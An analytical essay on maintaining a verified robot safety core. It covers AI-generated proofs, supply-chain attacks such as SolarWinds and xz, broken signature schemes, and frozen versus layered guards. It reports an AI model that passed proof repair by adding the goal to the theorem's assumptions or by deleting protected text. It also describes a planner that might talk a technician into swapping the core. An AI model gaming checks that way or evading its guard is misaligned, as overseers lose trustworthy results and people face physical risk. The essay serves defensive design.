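| Whole file | From the start | Up to 4 | 31 | 3 |
| Whole file | After the first failure | Up to 4 | 32 | 3 |
| Proof body only | From the start | Up to 4 | 29 | 0 |

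Isabelle accepted 144 of the final results, and 138 were valid repairs. In one of the other six, the model had added the statement it was supposed to prove to the theorem's assumptions. For the robot, that would be like proving that if the robot keeps to its speed limit, then it keeps to its speed limit. In the remaining five, the model had deleted protected text around the proof. Isabelle was right to accept these files, since every proof in them was valid. It could not detect that the theorem had been changed or that text was missing.

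Confining the model to the proof body prevented this, because the model could no longer change the theorem's statement, its assumptions or any definitions. Compared with the matching whole-file workflow, this restriction led to two fewer valid repairs out of 36 and about 14% more text to process. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a safety core, because the gap left by a failed repair is easier to notice than a complete proof of the wrong theorem.

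The real failures were harder to repair than the artificial ones. In the workflows that allowed up to four attempts, the model repaired the artificial failures in all 18 runs, but the real ones in only 11 to 14 of 18. It never repaired one of the real failures in 15 runs. Extra attempts mostly made the model more consistent on proofs it could already repair sometimes. A later trial with worked examples succeeded in 33 of 36 runs, but the team had also switched to a different service for running the model, so the examples may not explain the improvement. Twelve proofs from the researchers' own projects are too few to predict the success rate on other people's projects.

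A contract this strict would block some legitimate upgrades. If new sensor code makes an invariant false, editing proof bodies cannot make it true, and somebody must restate the invariant. Woodcock and colleagues recommend deliberately widening the contract in such cases. The robot's maker could go further and protect only the final theorem about the speed limit, the definitions and facts it depends on, and the list of permitted axioms. Agents could then rewrite every invariant and lemma in between, because a bad one would either be false or fail to support the final theorem.

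### Verifying whole programs

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents running on Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than the original seL4, and its developers did not design it for verification. The pair produced about 1.6 million lines of proof in Rocq. The project exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and took 102 days, including the time to build a framework for such proofs. For two people, that is at most about seven person-months, compared with roughly 20 person-years for the first seL4 proof.

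Their main theorem describes what can appear on the system's console. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a fixed set of error messages. This holds for the compiled files, with eight processor cores running at once and any number of power failures. Other results show that an ordinary program can't corrupt the kernel's memory and that a crash leaves the file system consistent.

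The xv6 proof covers several cores at once, which seL4's proofs still don't, but unlike them it doesn't show that programs can't learn one another's data. The xv6 theorem also restricts what the kernel may do without requiring it to do anything, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point to test runs to show that xv6 does respond. If the robot's core ran on such a kernel, no proof would guarantee that the kernel ever gave it processor time, so a command to brake could come too late.

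If the user overwrites the file containing the shell, the program that reads typed commands, the theorem no longer restricts console output, although the kernel stays protected. Updating the shell replaces this file, so the new shell needs its own proof before the guarantee about the console holds again.

People still did a lot of the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework, played a large part in choosing the intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper. They did not have to read the proofs. They have also moved the entire development from Rocq to Lean, which suggests that a maker who loses confidence in one proof checker may be able to switch to another.

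Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a broader project with a narrower goal, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses small test programs to feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these test programs, the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions on inputs under 64 MB, within a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

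Software generated the specifications from the existing tests, so they needed little human effort, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs in the process. "Does not crash" means much the same for every program, so the method could spread quickly from one library to the next. If the robot uses one of these libraries to read maps of the warehouse, the proof shows that a damaged map can't crash the test program, but not that the library puts the shelves in the right places.

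A rule about people and speeds needs its own specification, as security protocols do. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. They proved, for example, that the initial exchange of keys stays secret. One AI agent wrote specifications under human guidance, and others searched for proofs on their own. They produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof, made with AI models and expert guidance, that covers a complete Linux program on an x86 chip, the type of processor in ordinary PCs.

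These projects reduce the work of an upgrade more than the seL4 percentages suggest. If a fresh proof takes weeks instead of years, the maker may not need to repair the old one and can instead keep the final theorem, discard everything beneath it and have agents write a new proof. The 102 days for xv6 would still be too long for an urgent security fix. A second version could reuse the framework and should take much less time, but a first proof isn't enough to estimate how much less.

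Before relying on the agents, the robot's maker can test them on its last ten changes to the core. It could give them the old proof and the new code for each change, then record how many proofs they complete and how many hours the experts spend on the rest.

### What becomes scarce when proofs are cheap

Kleppmann (2025) foresaw much of this, arguing in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the AI will have to try again. That is right about ordinary mistakes, and every project described here depends on it. But Kleppmann also thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, which looks too confident after the Lean bugs of July 2026.

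Even a robot with a capable processor is unlikely to have the time and memory to check a million-line proof before installing an update, so it would probably have to trust a server to check it, as a very small chip would.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has already moved to the specification and the choice of models and assumptions. The Signal project has about 250 lines of proof for each line that people must trust, so the machine does nearly all the writing. But reading the roughly 26,000 trusted lines once, at a careful 100 lines an hour, would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. Later releases should be much quicker to review if most of those lines stay the same.

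The difficulty of writing proofs also gave some unplanned protection. A thief who stole the robot's signing keys would once have needed a team of experts as well, to produce an acceptable proof. Now the thief can ask an AI agent for a core that provably meets every written requirement but does harm by violating one that was left out, such as the requirement to accept later updates.

The effort of writing proofs used to limit how many changes reached reviewers. An agent can now attach a valid proof to each of fifty proposals in a week, so reviewers can no longer use the presence of a proof to pick out the few that deserve attention. They should spend most of their time on proposals that change the specification or its assumptions.

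Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. For the xv6 kernel, the term means a limit on what the console can print, and for the 123 libraries it means no crashes in certain test programs. A request to approve a new robot core should therefore give reviewers the theorem in plain words, including the braking strength, sensor delay and range of speeds it assumes.

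## Attacks through trusted update channels: SolarWinds and xz

A reviewer who approves the theorem about a new core also has to know that the file the robots receive is the program the theorem describes. In attacks on the company SolarWinds and the compression software xz, malicious code reached users in releases with genuine signatures. Both attacks exploited the difference between the source code people read and the files their machines run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, had shown in 1984 how much the two can differ.

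### A compiler that hides its own change

Programmers usually write a C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to compile each new version. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to abuse this:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognizes Unix's login program and compiles it wrongly, so that it also accepts a password the attacker knows.
2. Add more code that recognizes the compiler itself and inserts both additions whenever it compiles one.
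3. Compile this source, install the result, and delete both additions from the source.

From then on, clean source produces a compromised compiler, which produces a compromised login program. Reading either program's source does not reveal the compromise. According to *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, Thompson tried this on a test victim who never noticed, even after examining the machine code, because the compiler had also altered the tool that displays it.

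The robot's maker could therefore prove the core's source correct and still ship a core with no speed limit. Binary verification like that used for seL4 would detect the change, provided its own tools were built with an uncompromised compiler.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for the compiler itself. Suppose the maker suspects compiler A, has its source code, and also has an unrelated compiler, T. The maker then:

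1. compiles A's source with T to get A₁;
2. compiles A's source again, this time with A₁, to get A₂;
3. compares A₂ with A, byte by byte.

A₁ and A contain different bytes even if neither has been tampered with, because T and A generate machine code differently. But A₁ should behave as A's source describes. If A has not been tampered with and compiled itself from the same source, it behaves that way too, so A₂ and A should be identical. If A contains a hidden change of Thompson's kind, A₂ lacks it, so the two differ.

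The test works only if compilation is repeatable, with no dates or random values in the output. T can be slow or have unrelated faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden change. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler, Lisp compilers, and GCC, the large compiler that seL4's developers use.

In a mailing-list thread named after the dissertation, Gadi Evron (2009) objected that the problem continues up and down the chain of trust until people take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can be defined to include other components, which extends the test to them. Evron is right that the regress does not end, since the maker still needs some reason to trust T. But with the test, an attacker has to plant matching changes in two unrelated compilers, which is much harder than corrupting one.

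### SolarWinds: clean source, altered build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Intruders broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that the intruders altered Orion's automated build, which turns the source code into a finished product. They did not change the source repository, where programmers store the code and its history. They tested the build change in October 2019, months before they used it to add a backdoor, a hidden way to control the machines that ran Orion.

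CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the attackers' method. A program on the build server waited for an Orion build to begin, replaced one source file with a malicious version, and restored the original when the build ended. Before replacing the file, it checked that the original was the version the attackers expected, because a mismatch could have broken the build and might have led SolarWinds' programmers to investigate. Anyone who inspected the source before or after the build would have found it unchanged.

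SolarWinds then signed the result like any other release. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one backdoored component to 24 March 2020. The signature was valid because the company had made it with its own key, so the intruders did not need to steal the key. After installation, the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so a short trial of the new version could have ended before the backdoor became active.

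Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. Some never installed it, and others ran it on servers without internet access. From a sample of network records, SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor, and it says this agrees with government estimates. If that estimate is right, the intruders went on to attack less than 0.6% of the 18,000.

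The security firm FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own offices. In November 2020, an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to receive an employee's login codes, and the employee had not registered it. FireEye's chief executive told Congress that more than 100 staff worked on the case (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*). After running out of other leads, they converted FireEye's copy of the SolarWinds software back into readable code and found the backdoor. They told SolarWinds on 12 December, more than eight months after SolarWinds signed the backdoored software in March.

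SC Media reported that SolarWinds had earlier received two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, seemed related to the attack.

### xz: a trusted maintainer

xz is a compression program and library that many Linux systems use. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby project. In October 2021, someone calling themselves Jia Tan began to contribute small, useful changes. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, follows what happened next. During 2022, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. Cox thinks they were probably fakes created for that purpose. By the end of the year, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a first release.

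The xz attack began in February 2024, after more than two years of apparently honest work. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), an analysis of the project's history, suggests that better vetting might not have helped much. It points out that this pattern of work is hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic legitimate contributor.

xz's developers published its source in two forms. The repository showed every change, while a separate release archive gave Linux distributors a convenient package to build from. Archives often contain extra generated files, so a difference between the two was not suspicious in itself. Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in the repository, in files that looked like test data, but put the instructions that activated it only in the archives. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), in *xz backdoor*, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed those archives. Building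 xz from the repository gave a harmless program.

In the xz attack, the signature was valid because the attacker, Jia Tan, was an authorized signer. Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora's xz package had contained Jia Tan's public key since May 2023.

The intended target was the SSH server, which lets administrators log in to a machine remotely. The SSH server does not use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it to report its status to the system, and the library they added for this loaded xz. The backdoor could then run inside the SSH server and let the attacker execute commands without logging in. The robot's core could be exposed in the same way if its developers added a library for a minor convenience, because everything that library loads would become part of the trusted computing base.

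Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and disclosed the attack on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). The first backdoored release was then five weeks old and had reached mainly pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

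### Two attacks from late 2026

Attackers can also limit how long a malicious update is available. *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers altered the backup program's update files for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time. *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they did this several times. Computers that checked for an update during those minutes could receive a backdoor.

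This makes occasional checks of a download server unreliable. An outsider who downloads the file once an hour and compares it with the genuine one has a one in six chance of catching a single ten-minute change, and a one in twelve chance of catching a five-minute change. Every robot therefore has to check the file it receives.

In the other case, *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers abused the release workflows of Ethersphere, a software project. A release workflow automatically builds and publishes new versions. If it also signs them, an attacker who can start it gets a valid signature without seeing the key. A certificate stating that the project's official system built the file would also be true. The maker should therefore protect the permission to start a release as carefully as the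 signing key.

### How the defences compare

Some of the answers below depend on how a defence is set up. The answers for the two 2026 attacks also depend on details that the news reports don't make clear.

| Defence | SolarWinds | xz | AOMEI | Ethersphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Missed | Missed | Prevented if intruders on the server couldn't use the key | Missed if the workflow signs automatically |
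| Threshold signing | Missed if all signers use the same build | Probably missed | Prevented if the signers work away from the server | Prevented if someone outside the workflow must sign and checks the release |
| Transparency log | Missed | Missed | Prevented if the attackers couldn't add an entry; otherwise detectable | Detected if maintainers look for unexpected releases |
| Reproducible builds | Detected by rebuilding from the repository | Detected only by comparing builds from the repository and the archive | Detected if devices compare hashes | Missed if the attackers also changed the source |
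| Second reviewer of the source | Missed | Probably missed | Missed | Missed if the workflow can run without review |
| Proof checked on the device | Prevented only if the proof covers the machine code and forbids what the backdoor does | Prevented only if it also covers the libraries | Same condition as SolarWinds | Same condition as SolarWinds |

Requiring five signatures instead of one would have helped SolarWinds if each signer had built Orion separately and signed only a matching result. It would not have helped if all five had received the same altered file. For xz, requiring two signatures would have meant that Collin had to sign as well as Jia Tan. But by then Collin trusted Jia Tan and would probably have signed without rebuilding the archive.

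A second reviewer of SolarWinds' repository would have found nothing, since the malicious code was never there. In xz, a reviewer would have seen test files that people cannot easily read, and the instructions that activated the backdoor were in the release archive, not the repository. The second reviewer might also have been another of the attacker's identities. Someone using the name Hans Jansen supplied a change that the backdoor later relied on, then returned in 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the new version. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants in a meeting about software supply chains stressed the importance of knowing who develops the software they use. The robot's list of approvers should name people whose identities the maker has checked.

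A transparency log would have recorded the SolarWinds and xz releases as genuine, because the usual publishers issued them. It would have helped investigators establish afterwards exactly which files were released. A log could do much more against the AOMEI attack. If computers had rejected unlogged files, the attackers would have had to leave a permanent entry even to distribute a file for five minutes.

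A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. An independent rebuild of Orion from the repository would have produced a file without the backdoor, and the mismatch would have revealed the attack. SolarWinds later began building its software in three separate environments, with different login credentials for each, and comparing the results.

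Ordinary rebuilding would have missed the xz backdoor, because everyone who started from the malicious archive could have produced the same backdoored file and seen nothing wrong. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, built xz once from the archive and once from the repository. On NixOS, a Linux distribution that the attacker had not targeted, the two library files were identical, because the backdoor was included only in builds for targeted systems. When Malka imitated a targeted system, the files differed. The backdoored one was 258 kilobytes and the other was 210. The maker must therefore rebuild the core with the exact settings used for the robots.

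Malka also examined 17 versions of NixOS's basic build tools from 2017 to 2023. xz was reproducible in all of them, but in 12 versions one or two other packages were not. If builds of a core routinely differ, engineers may dismiss a difference caused by tampering as harmless. Rebuilding with the same corrupted compiler would not expose Thompson's attack, so at least one rebuild should use a compiler that has passed Wheeler's test.

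**Proofs.** This comparison is hypothetical because nobody had written a complete formal specification for Orion. If intruders altered the build of the robot's safety core in the same way, a proof about the source code would still be valid, and a robot that required only that proof would install the altered core. A robot that required a proof about the machine code would reject it, because no such proof could exist for a core that lets outsiders drive the robot at full speed past people.

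The same check might let a spying backdoor through, because a core could send the warehouse's camera images to a stranger and still obey the speed limit. The SolarWinds intruders wanted information, so a proof would have stopped them only if the specification also restricted what the software could send.

In the xz case, a proof about the SSH server's own code would have assumed that its libraries did not interfere with that code, and the backdoor broke this assumption. The proof would have to cover every library that shares memory with the server. The robot's maker can reduce this work by keeping the core in its own protected memory, with as few libraries as possible.

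Independent rebuilding would have helped most against SolarWinds and xz of the defences in the table. It also strengthens threshold signing. The maker could ask three people to build the core from the reviewed repository on separate machines, and have the robots require signatures from all three on the same hash. An intruder would then have to alter all three builds in the same way or get the change into the source, where reviewers could find it.

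### What these cases leave out

The robot's maker can't work out from two famous cases how likely an attack of this kind is in any given year. Investigators can report only the attacks that somebody discovers, and the reports don't show what share of the total that is. Two known cases suggest about twenty in total if one attack in ten is discovered, but they may be almost all of them if nine in ten are. Also, nobody has counted all the updates that attackers could have altered but didn't.

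The two discoveries were also unusual. The SolarWinds intruders attacked a security firm whose staff could take the software apart, and the xz backdoor slowed logins enough for an attentive developer to notice. An attacker who avoided both mistakes might have stayed hidden much longer, so the eight months it took to discover the SolarWinds backdoor and the five weeks for xz are poor guides to how soon someone would find a backdoor in a robot.

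Case reports also make signatures look less useful than they are. When a robot rejects a forged update, the maker may record only a failed installation and never learn that anyone attacked. The attacks that become famous are mostly those that got past signatures, so they are good evidence of what signatures miss but little help in estimating how many attacks signatures stop.

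## Freezing the core or letting it grow

The SolarWinds and xz attackers both needed an update channel. If the warehouse robot's core is in read-only memory and nobody can replace it, an attacker has no such channel. An altered build could still get in before the factory makes the chips. After that, there are no signing keys to steal and no approvers to deceive, but nobody can correct the core either.

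### What a frozen core avoids

A fixed core doesn't have to hold back a planner that keeps improving. If the core accepts any command that comes with a valid proof of safety, it only has to check proofs, and checking can stay simple however sophisticated the search for proofs becomes. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann plans research tools that work this way, with AI doing the hard search while the checker stays small and trusted.

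Two results from Anthropic show how much a mechanical checker helps. Its Claude Mythos Preview took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident the attack was correct. Later models produced four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie much new cryptography. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Lean's kernel had checked the proofs of 132 main statements. Readers still had to judge whether the formal statements matched the papers, but they didn't have to follow the proofs.

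But a system that is better at finding proofs is also better at finding faults in the checker, which weakens this argument. A frozen checker keeps its bugs permanently, as the iPhones vulnerable to checkm8 did. The robot's checker could at least be much smaller than Lean's, because checking braking distances requires only the algebra of real numbers.

A frozen core also never has to approve a successor, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle. People only have to decide once whether to trust its logic.

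### A fixed level beneath a learning system

A reader of one of Demski's project descriptions suggested a similar idea for AI systems in general. The reader suggested that theories are much harder to develop if they cover systems that can rewrite every part of themselves, and preferred to assume a "fixed meta level", in which the learning algorithm never changes but what it learns can become very powerful. Safety properties might then be easier to prove.

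Demski asked in reply how anyone would become confident that such a system was not rewriting itself. If people don't know what algorithm the trained system has learned to run, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own aims for self-improvement. Proving what the system would eventually converge to is not enough, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge. The reader answered that good guarantees would imply that any such agents were contained, but this assumes someone can obtain the guarantees.

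Demski's objection is strong against a fixed learning algorithm, which does not restrict what the trained system does. It is weaker against a safety core, because the core controls the motors directly and enforces the speed limit however the planner changes. But the core limits only what it controls, so a planner that can send messages might still persuade a technician to fit a different core, or tell a forklift to move. Freezing the core therefore removes only one opportunity to get around the safety constraints. Demski has also argued that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in a contest to deny it that chance.

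### Actions the specification does not mention

Suppose the maker fits the robot with an arm 1 m long that can turn at 3 radians per second. The tip can then move at 3 m/s even when the base is still. A core that limits only the speed of the base would let the arm hit someone at 3 m/s, or at up to 5 m/s if the base is also moving forwards at 2 m/s.

A frozen core doesn't recognize the arm's commands, so it can only block them all, which makes the arm useless, or let them all through, which leaves the arm unguarded. A warehouse that has paid for the arm will be tempted to wire it directly to the planner. The core's proof would still be valid, but the machine would be dangerous because the arm's commands would bypass the core.

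A more general rule would last longer. "No part of the machine may exceed 2 m/s within 3 m of a person" covers the arm, if the core has sensors that can measure it. It still doesn't cover a load that falls off the robot or a message that sets another machine moving.

Heavier loads or worn brakes can make a robot's specification out of date even when no features are added. A monitor may detect the change, but if the core is frozen, people can respond only by taking the robot out of service.

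### HAWK and the ageing of signatures

Cryptography can become unsafe when somebody learns something new about the mathematics, even if nothing in the robot or the warehouse changes. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, is a recent example. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

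HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to tell whether two lattices differ only in how they are described. Earlier researchers had proved that someone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether that was feasible. One of the model's agents considered the idea and rejected it too early, but a second agent found how to make it work.

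For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports a running time of about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. If each step took the same time, the older attack would need roughly 28,000 years on that server. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK now needs keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of its appeal.

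The security company Keyfactor reports that HAWK's designers could withdraw it without leaving any devices to repair, because nobody had deployed it. If the robot's maker had put a HAWK signature check with one of the larger keys in read-only memory and left the core replaceable, a thief still couldn't have forged an update in July. But the maker would have learned that its safety margin was much thinner than planned, and could have restored that margin only by replacing the chip in every robot. Otherwise it would have had to stop updates altogether or wait for the attack to improve.

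If the signature check had been replaceable, the maker could have used HAWK one last time to sign an update that switched to another scheme, as long as it did so before forgery became practical.

Publication would also have been harder to handle if HAWK had been deployed. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and released demonstration code in July. Such code could help thieves attack a deployed scheme, and Anthropic said that researchers, governments and companies needed to work out how to respond to a discovery of that kind.

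On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the companies are withholding their methods, and that the US government did not name the affected algorithms in its warning three days earlier. A maker whose robots use a permanently fixed algorithm therefore can't be sure whether they are affected, and couldn't repair them if they were. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA, the US intelligence agency responsible for securing those systems, has warned that some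 equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

Old signatures are less of a problem than old encrypted messages, which an eavesdropper can record now and decrypt years later. *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026), from the internet standards body IETF, explains that a forger needs a key that devices still trust. The maker is therefore safe if every robot stops trusting the old key before forgery becomes practical, but a robot with the key in read-only memory will always trust it.

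The replacement scheme may weaken over time too. The US standard ML-DSA also relies on lattices, and one of Anthropic's four papers describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind it. The attack is far from practical. According to The Hacker News, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest version of the standard. A group of 21 cryptographers expects the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards. Newer designs can fail much faster. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that researchers broke five of China's candidate designs on the second day of public review.

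A reported weakness in a cryptographic algorithm may turn out not to exist. On 31 July, a draft paper described a quantum algorithm that, if correct, would have seriously damaged confidence in lattice cryptography. Keyfactor reports that three other researchers refuted the argument about two weeks later. A maker that had rushed out a new signature scheme in the meantime would have risked a faulty update unnecessarily. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats agility, the ability to change algorithms, as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. The maker of a safety core needs that ability, but also needs time to check whether a change is necessary.

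HAWK is an argument against freezing the signature check while leaving the update channel open. It is a much weaker argument against freezing everything, because a forged signature is useless against a core that accepts no updates. The maker could also require every update to carry two signatures based on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. If each scheme had an independent 10% chance of being broken within ten years, the chance that both would be broken is 1%. If the robot accepted either signature alone, a forger would need only one of them to be broken, and the chance of that is 19%.

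### Dividing the core into layers

A layered design freezes a very small part and lets people replace the rest under rules that become stricter closer to it. seL4 similarly separates its mechanisms, such as message passing and access control, from policy. Each system's designers set the policy, which determines which programs may use the mechanisms and for what. Klein and colleagues describe the mechanisms as "formally verified once and for all". Designers can change the policy without another proof about the kernel's code, but the security theorems apply only to policies that meet certain conditions, which engineers can check for each system.

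An experiment with an unmanned helicopter gives some evidence that this separation works. Testers with full control of a Linux system running on seL4 tried to interfere with the helicopter's critical software and failed, although the same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the test vehicles. The experiment tested a fixed kernel and policy, so it doesn't show that either can be changed safely.

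On the robot, the core could read its policy from a short table that gives a distance d and a speed limit u. It would start braking

d + (v² − u²)/(2b)

metres from a person standing still, where v is the robot's speed and b the deceleration of its brakes. The maker would prove the core safe for every table in which d is at least 3 m and u is above zero and at most 2 m/s, and the core would reject any other table. A warehouse that often has visitors could then choose 4 m and 1 m/s without a new proof. At 4 m/s with normal brakes, the robot would start braking 7.75 m away.

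The table can't express a rule about an arm, so adding such a rule still requires a new mechanism and a new proof. seL4's mechanisms have changed too, and the proofs for its stricter processor-time limits took years.

Each layer needs a limit on what it can change:

| Layer | Who can replace it | What it may change | What it must never be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only root | Nobody, without a new chip | Which signed core starts; the rollback counter, upwards only | Its own code and keys |
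| Specification and release keys | A large group of keyholders, including a safety engineer | The rule for new cores; who signs them | The root |
| Core and proof checker | The release signers for the core, with a proof; the larger group for the checker | Which commands reach the motors | The root, the specification and the keys |
| Site policy | The warehouse's safety engineer | Wider zones and lower speeds | The limits in the specification |
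| Planner | The AI system | Routes and requested speeds | Any other layer |

No layer should be able to alter whatever approves its replacement. For example, if the core could write to the specification file, one bad core could approve every later one.

The root should contain as little as possible that depends on the warehouse or on cryptography. For example, a circuit that cuts power to the motors when speed exceeds 4 m/s, or when the core's regular signal stops, needs no keys or information about people. The signature check is the part most likely to become outdated, so using two signature schemes is most useful in the root.

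### Revising the guard in proposals for safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI system against a formal specification and a mathematical model of the world. Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began in 2024 with a similar plan. It aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

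By May 2026, the programme thought that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It had also moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the abilities it had planned to fund. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

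Ammann treats revision as a normal part of the work. People and AI systems would update models, specifications and guarantees as they learned more, using a database that keeps every version. The database could reject changes without a proof, and would recheck only what a change affected. Ammann also wants tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

This is close to the layered design, since a small checker supports specifications that people can revise. The plan is less definite about who may approve a looser specification or replace the checker. Its open questions include how the people affected should help choose acceptable risks and how someone who did not produce a proof can know that it describes the system in front of them. A robot maker could use the tools to prepare a new core but would still need its own rules for authorizing it.

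### Ten years in the warehouse

Suppose the robots stay in use for ten years and meet five problems. The table compares a completely frozen core, a core in which one set of keys can replace everything, and the layered design:

| Problem | Frozen | Fully replaceable | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier loads halve the braking strength | Unsafe unless the warehouse limits loads | New core | New braking figure, with a safety engineer's approval |
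| The maker adds an arm | Arm blocked or unguarded | New specification, core and proof | New specification, core and proof |
| Someone breaks a signature scheme | No effect on the core | Forged cores, unless the maker has already changed schemes | The second scheme still protects updates |
| A thief steals the keys for ordinary releases | No effect | The thief can replace everything | The thief needs a valid proof for the stored specification |
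| Someone finds a bug in the proof checker | Permanent | New checker | New checker, approved by the larger group |

People are tempted to keep using a frozen core after its assumptions have failed, or to bypass it when it gets in the way. A fully replaceable core is vulnerable to a bad change with genuine approval, whether from a thief, a mistaken engineer or an AI agent with too much access. With layers, the most likely failure is putting something in the wrong layer. If the maker freezes a braking figure in the root, nobody can correct it, and if the maker leaves the specification among the ordinary release files, a thief can loosen it. Layers also add interfaces to verify.

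Freezing the core is safer if outside changes are less likely to make it unsafe than updates are to introduce a dangerous fault. Suppose, as a rough example, that each update has a 0.5% chance of introducing such a fault and the maker releases two a year. The chance of at least one fault over ten years is then 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, so a frozen core is safer only if the yearly chance that an outside change makes it unsafe is below about 1%. With one update every two years, the ten-year risk from updates falls to about 2.5%, and the threshold for the frozen core falls to about 0.25% a year. These figures are invented, and the calculation favours updating because it assumes that updates correct every outside change in time.

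A simple robot that carries the same loads along the same fenced route might meet the 1% condition. The warehouse robot probably wouldn't, because its loads, equipment and surroundings change. The layered design with infrequent updates therefore suits it best. Before the first robot leaves the factory, a maker that freezes the core anyway should set a date for replacing the hardware.
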